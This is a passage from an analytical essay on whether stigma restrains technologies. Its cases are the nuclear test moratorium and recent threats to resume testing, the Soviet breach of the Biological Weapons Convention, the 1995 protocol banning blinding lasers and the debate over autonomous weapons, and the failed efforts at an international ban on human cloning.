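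The laboratories have done more than maintain old warheads. In 1997 the United States introduced a version of its B61 bomb that burrows into the ground before exploding. At the end of 2019 it deployed a low-yield warhead, modified from an existing design, on its submarines. It is now developing a successor, the W93, which it intends to certify without a test. The treaty does not cover missiles or other delivery systems. In October 2025 Russia announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and neither involved a nuclear explosion.

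A crude first bomb may not need a test. The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without testing its design, and South Africa built six bombs of a similar kind without an acknowledged test. Tests matter much more for compact, powerful warheads. Liang reports the National Academies' assessment that explosions below 100 tonnes would help with safety and with simple low-yield devices, and that explosions between 100 tonnes and 1 kiloton would let designers pursue and partly validate better weapons. Few governments would trust an entirely new hydrogen bomb that nobody had tested at a higher yield.

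The prohibition on nuclear testing restrains weapons development less in the old nuclear powers than in countries that have tested little. A country with records of a thousand explosions has much more data to check its simulations against than a country with records of three.

### How much of the halt was stigma

Sceptics about stigma have a good case on nuclear testing. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out about 85 percent of all nuclear tests, and Rusten argues that they would lose the most if testing resumed, because others would catch up. A country gives up little by accepting a ban that preserves its lead. France gathered data for its simulations in its last six tests and then signed the test ban treaty. China finished testing less than two months before the treaty opened for signature.

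But some temptation to test remained. Bush and many weapons scientists opposed the halt in 1992, and Congress imposed it despite their objections. Pressure from abroad also discouraged testing. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed in 1995 to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, and Rusten considers the promise of a test ban central to that agreement. A nuclear power that resumed testing would therefore risk weakening a treaty that keeps other countries from getting the bomb.

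India and China are harder for the sceptics to explain. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a senior scientist in India's 1998 tests, said that the hydrogen bomb tested that year had produced far less than the official yield. Other Indian officials disagreed. Another test could have settled the matter, but India has not carried one out, and doing so would risk the foreign nuclear trade it gained in 2008. Stigma, in the sense of lost partners and money, seems to restrain a government with a real reason to test. China, which has carried out 45 tests, would arguably gain more from new ones than the United States or Russia would, yet Rusten thinks China is extremely unlikely to resume testing first.

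China probably refrains from open testing in good part because the United States, Russia and India might all follow, which could leave it worse off. Russia has likewise promised to test only if the United States does. The situation resembles Katja Grace's game with a shared danger, in which each player's best choice is to copy the other. Testing has little or negative benefit while everyone abstains, but everyone's abstention depends on the norm, so neither stigma nor a lack of temptation fully describes the situation.

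The prohibition is a strong norm, but governments discuss its advantages and disadvantages too openly for it to be the taboo Rusten describes. It also happens to suit several of the countries best able to break it.

### The threats to resume testing

When Russia revoked its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023, officials said they only wanted parity with the United States, which had never ratified it. Russia kept its testing moratorium and even finished its 32 facilities in the monitoring network, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026).

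President Trump's announcement at the end of October 2025 was a more serious challenge. He wrote that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and that the process would begin immediately. Within days his energy secretary said this meant tests without nuclear explosions. But TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* quotes Trump telling *60 Minutes* that Russia and China were testing secretly underground and that the United States would test too. President Putin told his officials to prepare options, and Kommersant reports that they received instructions to ready the Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya. That autumn the United States also voted against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty for the first time. The vote was 168 to 1, with Russia and China in favor.

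In February 2026 the State Department official Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting a decoupled nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020, and of preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes. China called the charge groundless. A colleague of DiNanno's later put the event at magnitude 2.75. The formula above gives a yield of about 5 tonnes for an ordinary underground explosion, or very roughly 100 to 200 tonnes for one muffled by a chamber in hard rock. An explosion of that size would be worth hiding, though the formula is unreliable for such small events.

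The seismic evidence is inconclusive. The CTBTO's network recorded two tiny events 12 seconds apart, far below the level at which it can identify an explosion. The Norwegian institute NORSAR found stronger compression waves than shear waves, as an explosion would produce, but warned that a single station can record the same pattern from an earthquake. Liang reports that NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. The Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026) cited an earlier statement by the CTBTO's head that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. This is weak support, since the network might well miss a test of the size alleged. Inspectors could visit the site if the treaty were in force, but the United States and China are both preventing it from taking effect.

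The Washington Times (2026) quotes Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, as saying that keeping to zero yield while rivals test would leave the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". This reasoning is worrying because it makes a belief in secret violations enough to justify an open one, whether or not anybody has proved the American charge. The strongest remedy on offer is Rusten's suggestion that the nuclear powers install neutron detectors at one another's test sites, which could show whether an experiment had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. The head of the NNSA had publicly proposed the idea in 2023. Of the five early nuclear powers, only France has closed its test site.

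So far the United States has not resumed nuclear explosions. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve the detection of decoupled tests. In October Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that no state was openly violating the treaty. In November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Trump intended to discuss nuclear weapons with the Russian and Chinese leaders at a summit in Shenzhen. In mid-November Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026) reported that Russia still observed its moratorium but would answer any test. The United States and Russia both present a possible test of their own as a response to another country's, while China says it will keep to its moratorium. This suggests that the norm still has some force, though it gives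 little protection if a government believes a rival has already cheated.

### A ban on development without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 applies at a much earlier stage of development than any test ban. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for peaceful or protective purposes. The convention has no inspectors, because the Soviet Union would not accept them on its territory and Western governments doubted that inspections could work. The United States had given up its own program in 1969 and regarded the weapons as of little military value, so it had less reason to insist on inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

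A treaty that prohibits a purpose is very hard to check from outside. The same steel tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and defensive research often requires the same dangerous germs. Developing a biological weapon produces no signal like the shock wave of a nuclear test, and a satellite photograph can't show what a laboratory's work is for or what a data center is training.

The Soviet government took advantage of this almost at once. It was one of the three governments that held the official copies of the treaty, and in 1973, a year after signing, it began setting up a network called Biopreparat. This was officially a civilian organization that made medicines and vaccines, but it ran a large part of a program to turn anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases into weapons, alongside the military's own laboratories. Ken Alibek, its deputy head until 1992, later said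 that it employed more than 30,000 people at several dozen sites, and that the whole Soviet program employed about 60,000. He also said that one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of war. Figures from a single defector deserve some caution, but American officials later saw the Stepnogorsk plant and helped dismantle it.

The scale of the Soviet program counts against the suspicion, shared by the law professor Watts, that states gave up biological weapons partly because they were not very useful. The American government may have thought so, but the Soviet government, with the same science available to it, spent heavily on them for two decades.

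### Sverdlovsk and the admission

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died, and livestock died up to 50 kilometers away. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. American intelligence suspected the truth, and the US government raised the matter publicly in 1980. But some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, among them Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade the United States to give up its own biological weapons program. Meselson was not able to take a team to the city until 1992. They found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that was directly downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

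The leak killed dozens of people but did not end the program, because the government controlled what the public knew about it. Much of the anthrax work moved to Stepnogorsk, and the program continued to grow in the 1980s. This should trouble people who think that a taboo needs a disaster, since an accident can hardly serve as a warning if nobody outside is sure what happened.

Insiders revealed the secret. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the program in detail. The American and British governments then privately pressed Gorbachev about it. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites and saw fermenters and explosive test chambers that made little sense for vaccines, but their hosts denied everything. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had continued in breach of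 the convention, ordered it to stop, and acknowledged that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths.

### A norm kept in public and broken in private

The Soviet government never defended biological weapons or claimed a right to have them. It hid its program behind an elaborate civilian cover and lied about the deaths it caused. This shows that Soviet leaders cared enough about the stigma to want to avoid it, and that they could do so more easily by keeping the weapons secret than by giving them up. A weapon that nobody knows about can't deter an enemy, but they evidently accepted that drawback.

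A true taboo should have restrained people even in secret. Pasechnik seems to have felt something like it, and was reportedly horrified by his work. But thousands of trained biologists and doctors stayed in the program. Many believed that the United States was doing the same. Alibek has written that he was convinced of this until he visited former American weapons sites at the end of 1991 and found no sign of a program. The lack of inspections therefore let the Soviet Union cheat and also kept honest countries from proving that they weren't cheating. Such proof might have removed one of the Soviet program's main excuses.

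Breaking a taboo can also become more attractive when every other country obeys it, because the only country with a weapon has an advantage it would not have in an open race. Nuclear testing is different because other countries would know about a large test and could respond.

The convention has still done some good. It has more than 180 members, no government openly claims to possess biological weapons, and Yeltsin chose to renounce the Soviet program when he could have withdrawn from the treaty. But South Africa, a member since 1975, also violated it by running a smaller secret program in the 1980s. The Russian military never opened its own biological laboratories to foreign visitors, and later Russian governments went back to denying that the Soviet offensive program had existed. Since 2021 the US State Department has said that Russia still has an offensive program, which Russia denies.

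Members spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing the commercial secrets of honest companies. The 1991 visits partly support this argument, since experts who walked through the buildings could not get an admission from their hosts. But the experts knew which buildings to visit and what to look for only because Pasechnik had told them.

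## Blinding lasers and the question of military value

Like the ban on biological weapons, the ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspectors, yet it seems to have held much better. Governments adopted it in October 1995, when several armies had prototypes but none had fielded the weapons in large numbers. Supporters of pre-emptive bans often cite it as their best precedent. Sceptics answer that armies hardly wanted the weapons they gave up.

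### What the weapons could do

By the 1990s armies routinely used lasers to measure distances and mark targets. A blinding laser is a similar device that a soldier points at people's eyes. Visible and near-infrared light passes through the front of the eye, and the lens focuses it on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back. If a beam fills a pupil 7 millimeters wide and the eye focuses it to a spot 0.02 millimeters wide, its intensity increases by a factor of

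(7 / 0.02)² ≈ 120,000.

*Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban, gives a close figure of 100,000 or more. The laser's heat kills the part of the retina it strikes, and a very short pulse can also burst blood vessels. Even a burn at the edge of the retina may cause bleeding that spreads to the center of the eye and blocks sight. Doctors had no effective treatment. Binoculars make the injury worse, because a lens 50 millimeters wide collects about 50 times as much light as the pupil.

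By some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million on such weapons by 1995 without fully fielding one. It sent two types to the Gulf War in 1991 but did not use them. Its most advanced project was the rifle-mounted Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS). The Army described it as a device for finding and disabling enemy sights and sensors, but it could also burn a retina from 3,000 feet away. On 31 August 1995 the US government approved a $16.8 million contract for 50 prototypes, as part of a $275 million plan to buy about 2,500.

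The Chinese company Norinco was more candid. It offered the ZM-87 "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines that spring, and its sales leaflet listed injuring enemy eyes among the main uses. Norinco claimed the device could do this at two to three kilometers. The device weighed about 73 pounds with its tripod.

### How an obscure proposal became a treaty

In 1986, at an international Red Cross conference, Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring it illegal to use lasers against people. Doswald-Beck (1996), an ICRC lawyer who took part in the campaign, recounts what followed in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. She recalls that a few governments interested in the weapons objected, and that most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction.

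The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The experts examined whether anyone was likely to make the weapons in quantity, what a laser does to the eye, and how blindness compares with other war wounds. The comparison seemed necessary because opponents of a ban argued that a soldier was better off blind than dead. At the last meeting, which 37 officials from 22 countries attended, participants disagreed about whether existing law forbade blinding lasers, but the vast majority wanted a specific treaty.

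Many governments remained indifferent. Officials readily accepted that armies should protect civilians, but some found it hard to believe that the law limited how badly one could injure a soldier in battle. Blinding lasers strike only what they are aimed at and do not kill, so the usual objections to cruel weapons did not apply well to them.

The campaign against landmines created an opportunity for the proposal. In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which governments can add protocols on particular weapons. The conference was meant to tighten the rules on mines, and Sweden had to press hard before the other governments would leave room for a new protocol.

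In September 1994 the ICRC published a brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?* There were hardly any victims of lasers to show, so the cover pictured soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Associations of doctors, veterans and blind people joined the campaign. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol and only the United States openly opposed one. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* quotes the American delegate, Michael Matheson, as saying that the difficulties for legitimate lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits". The conference was likely to require consensus, so American opposition alone could have blocked the protocol.

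The United States changed its position within eight months. In May Human Rights Watch published details of ten American programs, and the Pentagon began a high-level review. Norinco's leaflet made it harder for other governments to dismiss the weapons as a distant prospect. At the end of July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Secretary of Defense William Perry in support of a ban. On 1 September, the day after the LCMS contract, Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and supported negotiations to ban their use. The conference opened in Vienna later that month. The chairman wanted a quick result and set aside only four half-day sessions for the laser protocol. Delegates failed to agree on landmines but adopted the protocol on 13 October. It took effect in July 1998.

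### The arguments that persuaded governments

Campaigners contrasted blindness, which lasts for life, with ordinary war wounds. According to figures cited by Human Rights Watch, about 60 percent of people wounded by conventional weapons recover completely and one in ten is permanently incapacitated. The campaigners also denied that lasers would save lives. A soldier who has just lost his sight can't defend himself, and an attacker who can't tell from a distance whether the laser worked will probably shoot him as well.

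Some critics doubt that blindness deserves its own law. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* points out that the law bans lasers that blind people but permits lasers that burn them. An earlier Just Security article argues that medical advances are undermining the claim that blindness is irreversible. The second objection is weaker, since doctors still can't do much for a badly burned retina. But the first suggests that governments were not simply banning the cruelest weapons.

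They also worried about who else would get the lasers. The ICRC warned that mass-produced blinding lasers would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and would soon reach terrorists and criminals. The low price was a forecast, since each LCMS was to cost at least $85,000. But the idea of terrorists using lasers did not seem far-fetched in 1995. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway that March, had reportedly planned to attack a police headquarters with a laser.

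Experts at the 1991 meeting had predicted that rich countries would keep blinding lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 paper written with a Harvard Law School clinic, says this reasoning helped convince armies they would be better off if nobody had the weapons than if everybody did. Bill Joy made a similar case for giving up biological weapons, and neither argument depends on moral horror.

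### What the protocol forbids

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids countries to use lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is the weapon's only purpose in combat or one of several. The ban covers weapons meant to blind unenhanced vision, meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. Members also promise not to transfer such weapons to anyone. The ICRC had pressed for the treaty to mention weapons with several purposes. The United States had proposed only the words "specifically designed", which the French delegate took to mean "exclusively designed", a reading that would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose.

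Members remain free to develop, make and store blinding lasers. Ten countries wanted to prohibit production, but four objected that a ban would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. The conference recognized "the need for achieving the total prohibition" of the weapons but postponed the question of production. No later conference has added a production ban.

Members must take all feasible precautions against blinding people with their other lasers, for example by training their troops. But the protocol exempts blindness that is an incidental effect of legitimate use, including use against optical equipment. This leaves a gap, because a laser aimed at binoculars can blind the person holding them without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that such blindness is deliberate and so can't count as incidental. Her reading is sensible, but it does not fully close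 the gap, because the main prohibition covers only weapons designed to blind unenhanced vision. An engineer could arguably design a laser to blind people through their gunsights without making a prohibited weapon.

The negotiators also defined blindness as a visual acuity of less than 20/200, which means a person can't see at 20 feet what most people see at 200. Eye specialists advised against this measure because it is better suited to the blurred vision of cataracts than to the damage from a hole burned in the retina. But some delegations insisted on a number, and one said its weapons designers needed one.

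### What stopped and what went ahead

The Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the LCMS on 5 October 1995, the day negotiators settled the protocol's text. The text did not require this. Human Rights Watch had suspected that Perry's wording in September was meant to protect the LCMS, and much of that wording went into the protocol, along with an exemption for lasers used against optical equipment. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 2009, so the treaty did not oblige it to cancel the LCMS in 1995.

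| Device | Purpose | Under the protocol | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCMS (United States) | Officially, disabling sights and sensors | Arguably lawful | Canceled in October 1995 |
| ZM-87 (China) | Injuring eyes, damaging sensors | Use and transfer forbidden | Apparently withdrawn from sale |
| Dazzlers | Overwhelming sight temporarily | Lawful | US forces used them in Iraq |
| Rangefinders and target designators | Aiming other weapons | Lawful, with precautions | Common in modern armies |
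| High-energy lasers | Destroying drones and rockets | Lawful | Israel has built one, Iron Beam |

There are signs that some ZM-87s survived. Press reports in 2003 said that North Korean troops had aimed one at two American helicopters. Human Rights Watch's claim in its 2015 paper that nobody has ever produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict may be too strong. American military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, possibly because troops turned rangefinders on people. But there is no good evidence that any army has used purpose-built blinding lasers on a significant scale.

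Dazzlers are lawful because they are meant to have only a temporary effect. Whether the effect is temporary depends partly on distance, since a laser strong enough to dazzle someone far away may permanently injure someone close to it. In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding sailors with a laser. China replied that its crew had used only a hand-held speed detector and a pointer.

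High-energy lasers have developed furthest as a defense against drones. The Lieber Institute's *The Drone Threat, the Laser Response, and the Law* describes how Iron Beam tracks an incoming projectile with a thermal camera while two lasers heat it. Russia, China and Iran reportedly have similar weapons or are developing them. So the protocol has not stopped armies from developing lasers in general, including ones far more powerful than the LCMS.

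### Why armies gave them up

The sceptics are right that blinding lasers had limited military value. Human Rights Watch interviewed people in the American programs and concluded that the lasers would add little on a battlefield already full of accurate long-range weapons. A gunner could not easily tell whether the beam had struck its target. After decades of work, the Army still had no finished tactics for using lasers. Its own lawyers expected soldiers to use them only where they could also have used ordinary lawful weapons, so it had an obvious substitute. Human Rights Watch had a reason to stress the lasers' limited value, since the law of war weighs suffering against military need. But Perry reportedly found little support among senior officers for blinding as a method of war.

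Even so, parts of the American military wanted the lasers. The Army was ready to buy the LCMS, and the Marine Corps ranked a similar device fourteenth on a list of 29 types of equipment it needed for close combat. But the temptation was small, since the whole $275 million plan was worth about a thousandth of one year's American defense budget.

Stigma explains the timing better. When the LCMS was canceled, five weeks after the contract, the programs had become public, members of Congress were objecting, and the United States was negotiating a ban in front of other governments. In terms of the earlier inequality, Human Rights Watch had made exposure almost certain. The LCMS had not become heavier, more expensive or less useful in those five weeks.

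But the cancellation may also have been a bargaining move. The Pentagon official who announced it at a news briefing gave a self-interested reason, the opportunity to stop the spread of "a new and dangerous weapon". Another Pentagon official, Jan Lodal, said that "many people were uncomfortable with" blinding and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. Both parts of his explanation were probably necessary. If the generals had badly wanted the weapon, they might have kept it despite the discomfort. Without the discomfort, an unneeded program could have gone on spending money, as these programs had for years.

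Fear of reciprocity also mattered. American troops relied heavily on binoculars, sights and rangefinders. Goggles that block one wavelength of laser light are useless against another. But the same fear had led the Marines to ask for a laser of their own, so it could as easily have produced an arms race. The protocol also gives weak protection against a determined enemy, who could legally build and store the weapons until a war began. Fear of reciprocity explains why the United States would prefer a world without blinding lasers, but not why it gave up its own before the protocol was in force.

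Blinding lasers are therefore a better case for early stigma than most of those the sceptics dismiss, because somebody was able to build the weapon, had a contract to do so and stopped. They also count against the strict claim that a taboo needs a disaster first, since doctors had recorded only two laser injuries among American soldiers in the Gulf War, one of them during exercises among friendly forces. But the campaign drew on the memory of gas warfare, so an earlier disaster with a different weapon may have helped.

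### A precedent for autonomous weapons

In 2015 Human Rights Watch proposed the protocol as a model for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which would choose their own targets. It argued that governments had already banned one weapon because people found it abhorrent and feared its spread, and that the ban had not held back useful lasers, including those used in eye surgery. It acknowledged that autonomous weapons could transform war in a way that blinding lasers never would have, but thought this made a ban more urgent.

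The law professor Rebecca Crootof replied within weeks. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) combined her own study of successful bans with Watts's work on which weapons are easy or hard to regulate. She listed 12 conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed, and found that most held for blinding lasers. Governments knew exactly what they were giving up, the ban was narrow, and dazzlers could often do the same job.

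Crootof thought only one of the 12 conditions, the strength of the public campaign, clearly favored a ban on autonomous weapons. The weapons can react faster than people and go where people could not survive, so they have no easy substitute. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a person or a program chose a target. Her criticism is a strong objection to using the laser protocol as evidence that armies will give up a weapon they value. It doesn't refute Human Rights Watch's claim that a ban is urgent, because the military value that makes armies reluctant to give up a weapon also makes the weapon alarming.

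Negotiations since then have mostly supported her view. Members of the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013. In October 2026, 163 countries voted at the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling for negotiations on rules. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five that voted against it: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. At a CCW review conference in Geneva the next month, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiating rules to limit machines that can kill without human control. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia led to a weaker agreement.

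On 21 November the conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling this a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once.

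The CCW works by consensus, as the conference in Vienna did, so procedure alone can't explain why the outcomes were so different. In 1995 the main opponent had a small program that its generals hardly defended, and it changed its mind within months. The countries resisting a treaty on autonomous weapons expect them to matter greatly in future wars. The campaign may also be running out of time to win a pre-emptive ban. Activists say armies in a few conflicts have already used drones that can strike on their own, so a treaty in 2028 might require some governments to give up weapons they have tried and found useful.

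## Human cloning and the question of demand

Human cloning never had a customer like the US Army, which had a contract for blinding lasers before it gave them up. Governments rushed to ban cloning humans in 1997, when no scientist could have done it, and no cloned child is known to have been born since. People who believe early stigma can restrain a technology count this as a success, while sceptics think hardly anybody wanted a clone.

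### How cloning works

Almost every cell in an animal's body has a nucleus containing a full set of the animal's DNA. To clone the animal by nuclear transfer, scientists remove the nucleus from an egg, fuse the egg with a body cell from the animal they want to copy, and give it a jolt of electricity. If this works, the egg starts to divide as though a sperm had fertilized it. Within five or six days it becomes a blastocyst, a hollow ball of roughly a hundred cells.

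In research cloning (also called therapeutic cloning), scientists take the blastocyst apart and grow stem cells from it. These cells can turn into any tissue and match the person who supplied the body cell. In reproductive cloning, a doctor places the blastocyst in a womb. The steps up to the blastocyst are the same, so a laboratory that gets better at research cloning is also solving much of the problem of making a cloned baby.

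A clone is more like a younger identical twin than a copy of a person. UNESCO's *REPORT OF THE WORKING GROUP OF IBC ON HUMAN CLONING* (2008) points out that cloning can't produce identical people, because clones develop under different conditions and their genes don't all switch on and off in the same way.

That switching also makes cloning so unreliable. A skin cell carries chemical marks that turn off the genes an embryo needs. The egg has to clear these marks within hours, but it often clears only some. Most cloned embryos therefore die, and many pregnancies fail. Cloned calves and lambs are often abnormally large, and some die soon after birth from faulty lungs or other defects. Those that survive infancy tend to do much better.

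| Clones | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly the sheep (born 1996) | 29 | 13 | 1 |
| First cloned dog (2005) | 1,095 | 123 | 2, one of which died within weeks |
| Monkeys cloned from fetal cells (reported 2018) | 79 | 21 | 2 |
| Monkeys cloned from adult cells (same study) | 181 | 42 | 2, both of which soon died |

The public learned in February 1997 of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely recounts in *Human reproductive cloning* (2020) that people immediately began to talk about cloned humans, but primate eggs proved much more difficult than sheep eggs, dividing a few times and then stopping. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk claimed in 2004 to have obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, but by the end of 2005 his work had turned out to be fraudulent. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's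 group in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs before it obtained monkey stem cells in 2007. In 2013 it succeeded with human embryos, partly by adding caffeine to the fluid that held the eggs, and other laboratories soon repeated the result. The group never tried to start a pregnancy.

So scientists developed most of the technique for human cloning despite the norm against it. They had another purpose and respectable funding, and they stopped at the step that nearly everyone condemned.

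### Bans without a treaty

International bodies condemned reproductive cloning within months of the news about Dolly. In November 1997 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration that reproductive cloning "shall not be permitted", and the World Health Organization passed similar resolutions. None of these was binding. The Council of Europe went further in 1998 with a protocol that forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. The protocol binds only the countries that ratify it, and 23 of the council's 47 members had done so by 2016, according to Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*.

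National laws came more slowly. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, reported in 2004 that 21 countries explicitly banned reproductive cloning and another eight interpreted their existing laws as banning it. A United Nations University study found more than 50 countries with bans in November 2007, according to Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*. Press reports from about 2018 often give a figure of 70. The totals depend on whether one counts guidelines and indirect prohibitions, but many countries clearly still have no ban. The United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning, though some states ban it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claims authority over any attempt.

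Where laws exist, the penalties can be severe. UNESCO's working group listed prison terms of 15 years in Australia for placing a cloned embryo in a body and up to five years in Belgium for reproductive cloning. The Australian law avoids a difficulty that most bans on development face, because putting an embryo into a womb is a single act and the doctor knows when she is doing it.

Public opinion supports the bans. In Gallup's regular polls of Americans since 2001, fewer than one in five have called human cloning morally acceptable. Around a third have said this about cloning animals.

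Some of this opposition resembles a taboo in the strict sense. The American bioethicist Leon Kass argued in 1997 that people's revulsion at cloning expressed wisdom they might not be able to put into arguments. Other objections are about consequences. Langlois describes fears that a clone would feel burdened by knowing how the original person's life had gone, or that parents would expect the child to repeat it. Defenders of cloning appealed to reproductive freedom and the needs of infertile people. But both sides mostly agreed that trying it would be unethical for the time being, because it was too dangerous for mother and child. That agreement would weaken if cloning became safe.

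Although reproductive cloning had so little support, countries at the United Nations failed to agree on a treaty against it. France and Germany proposed one in 2001, but the Vatican, the United States and Costa Rica wanted it to cover research cloning too. Countries that regarded embryos as human beings feared that a ban on reproductive cloning alone would imply approval of making embryos and destroying them for research. Britain, Belgium, Singapore and others had legalized such research or were investing in it, and would not sign a treaty that prohibited it. Langlois attributes the failure to this dispute.

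In November 2003 a committee of the General Assembly voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the question for two years, according to the United Nations. The question came up again sooner, but with no better result. Ian Wilmut, who led the team that created Dolly, told the Center for Public Integrity that the Americans were "trying to block everything" and so missing the chance to outlaw reproductive cloning worldwide. The delay suited some of the Americans' opponents. A Danish diplomat said time was on his side, since five more years would bring significant research.

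The General Assembly settled for a declaration in March 2005. It asked countries to ban all forms of human cloning to the extent that they were "incompatible with human dignity" or with protecting human life. Each government could interpret that condition as it liked. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. Germany voted for the declaration and France voted against it, although they had begun the process together.

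The 34 votes against the text did not reflect support for reproductive cloning. According to the United Nations record, China, India, France and Britain opposed reproductive cloning but objected that the text also prohibited research cloning, or could be read that way. Norway opposed both kinds of cloning but voted no because the text lacked consensus. Singapore's delegate said there was "still unanimity that reproductive cloning should be banned". Many Islamic countries abstained because they had not agreed among themselves about embryo research, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*.

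UNESCO then tried again. Its working group on cloning recommended a binding convention in 2008, withdrew the idea as premature in 2009, and returned to it in 2010. The United States, Germany and Brazil resisted, and the effort lapsed in 2011. Langlois, who attended several of the meetings, thinks procedure was partly to blame. The committee of independent experts insisted on consensus, which gave every member a veto, and its public session on cloning in 2011 lasted little more than an hour. By 2015 both the experts and the government representatives supported a ban, but UNESCO had not started drafting one when Langlois wrote.

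Her explanation is useful but incomplete. The working group's 2011 draft had already left research cloning to national governments, which should have removed the main obstacle, but the experts still couldn't agree. Some of them doubted that the psychological harm to a clone was a strong enough reason for a ban, so there was a little more disagreement about reproductive cloning itself than the speeches in New York suggested. Brendan Tobin, a co-author of the United Nations University study, said in 2007 that without a ban it was "just a matter of time" before clones walked among us. Nearly twenty years later, there is still no treaty and no sign of a cloned child.

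### The people who said they would do it

In the years after Dolly, several people announced that they would clone a human being. Richard Seed, an American physicist, attracted much press coverage but seems never to have made an attempt. Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, and Panayiotis Zavos, a reproductive physiologist in Kentucky, promised a clone within two years, and both later claimed to have started pregnancies. Greely writes that neither announced a birth, but Antinori told an Italian magazine in 2009, without offering evidence, that he had helped to produce three cloned children. The same year, Zavos told *The Independent* that he had placed 11 cloned embryos in four women without achieving a lasting pregnancy. Nobody has confirmed this either, but if it is true, at least one person has tried to clone a human being.

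The Raëlians, a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, founded a company called Clonaid in 1997. It ran a laboratory in a former school in Nitro, West Virginia, until the FDA intervened. A lawyer whose baby son had died after heart surgery funded the laboratory, reportedly with about $500,000, in the hope of having the boy cloned. Clonaid moved abroad, and in December 2002 it announced that a cloned girl called Eve had been born. By 2004 it claimed 14 cloned children. It never let outsiders test any of them, supposedly to protect the families' privacy, and hardly anyone believes its claims.

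A simple DNA comparison between a child and the person supposedly cloned would have shown whether the child was a clone, and Clonaid had every reason to want one if its claims were true. Clonaid also lacked the skill to clone a human. Mitalipov's experienced team needed another decade just to get stem cells from a cloned human embryo.

### Greely's puzzle

People stopped announcing plans to clone babies at about the time such plans became realistic. After 2013 scientists knew they could clone human embryos, and after 2018 they knew cloned monkey embryos could become healthy monkeys. Yet in February 2020 Greely could find nobody who had tried to make a cloned baby since 2013, or even said they intended to. This puzzled him, because there were still grieving parents, ambitious young scientists, and billionaires with large egos, some of whom were openly pursuing immortality. He offered some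 possible explanations but admitted he didn't know the reason.

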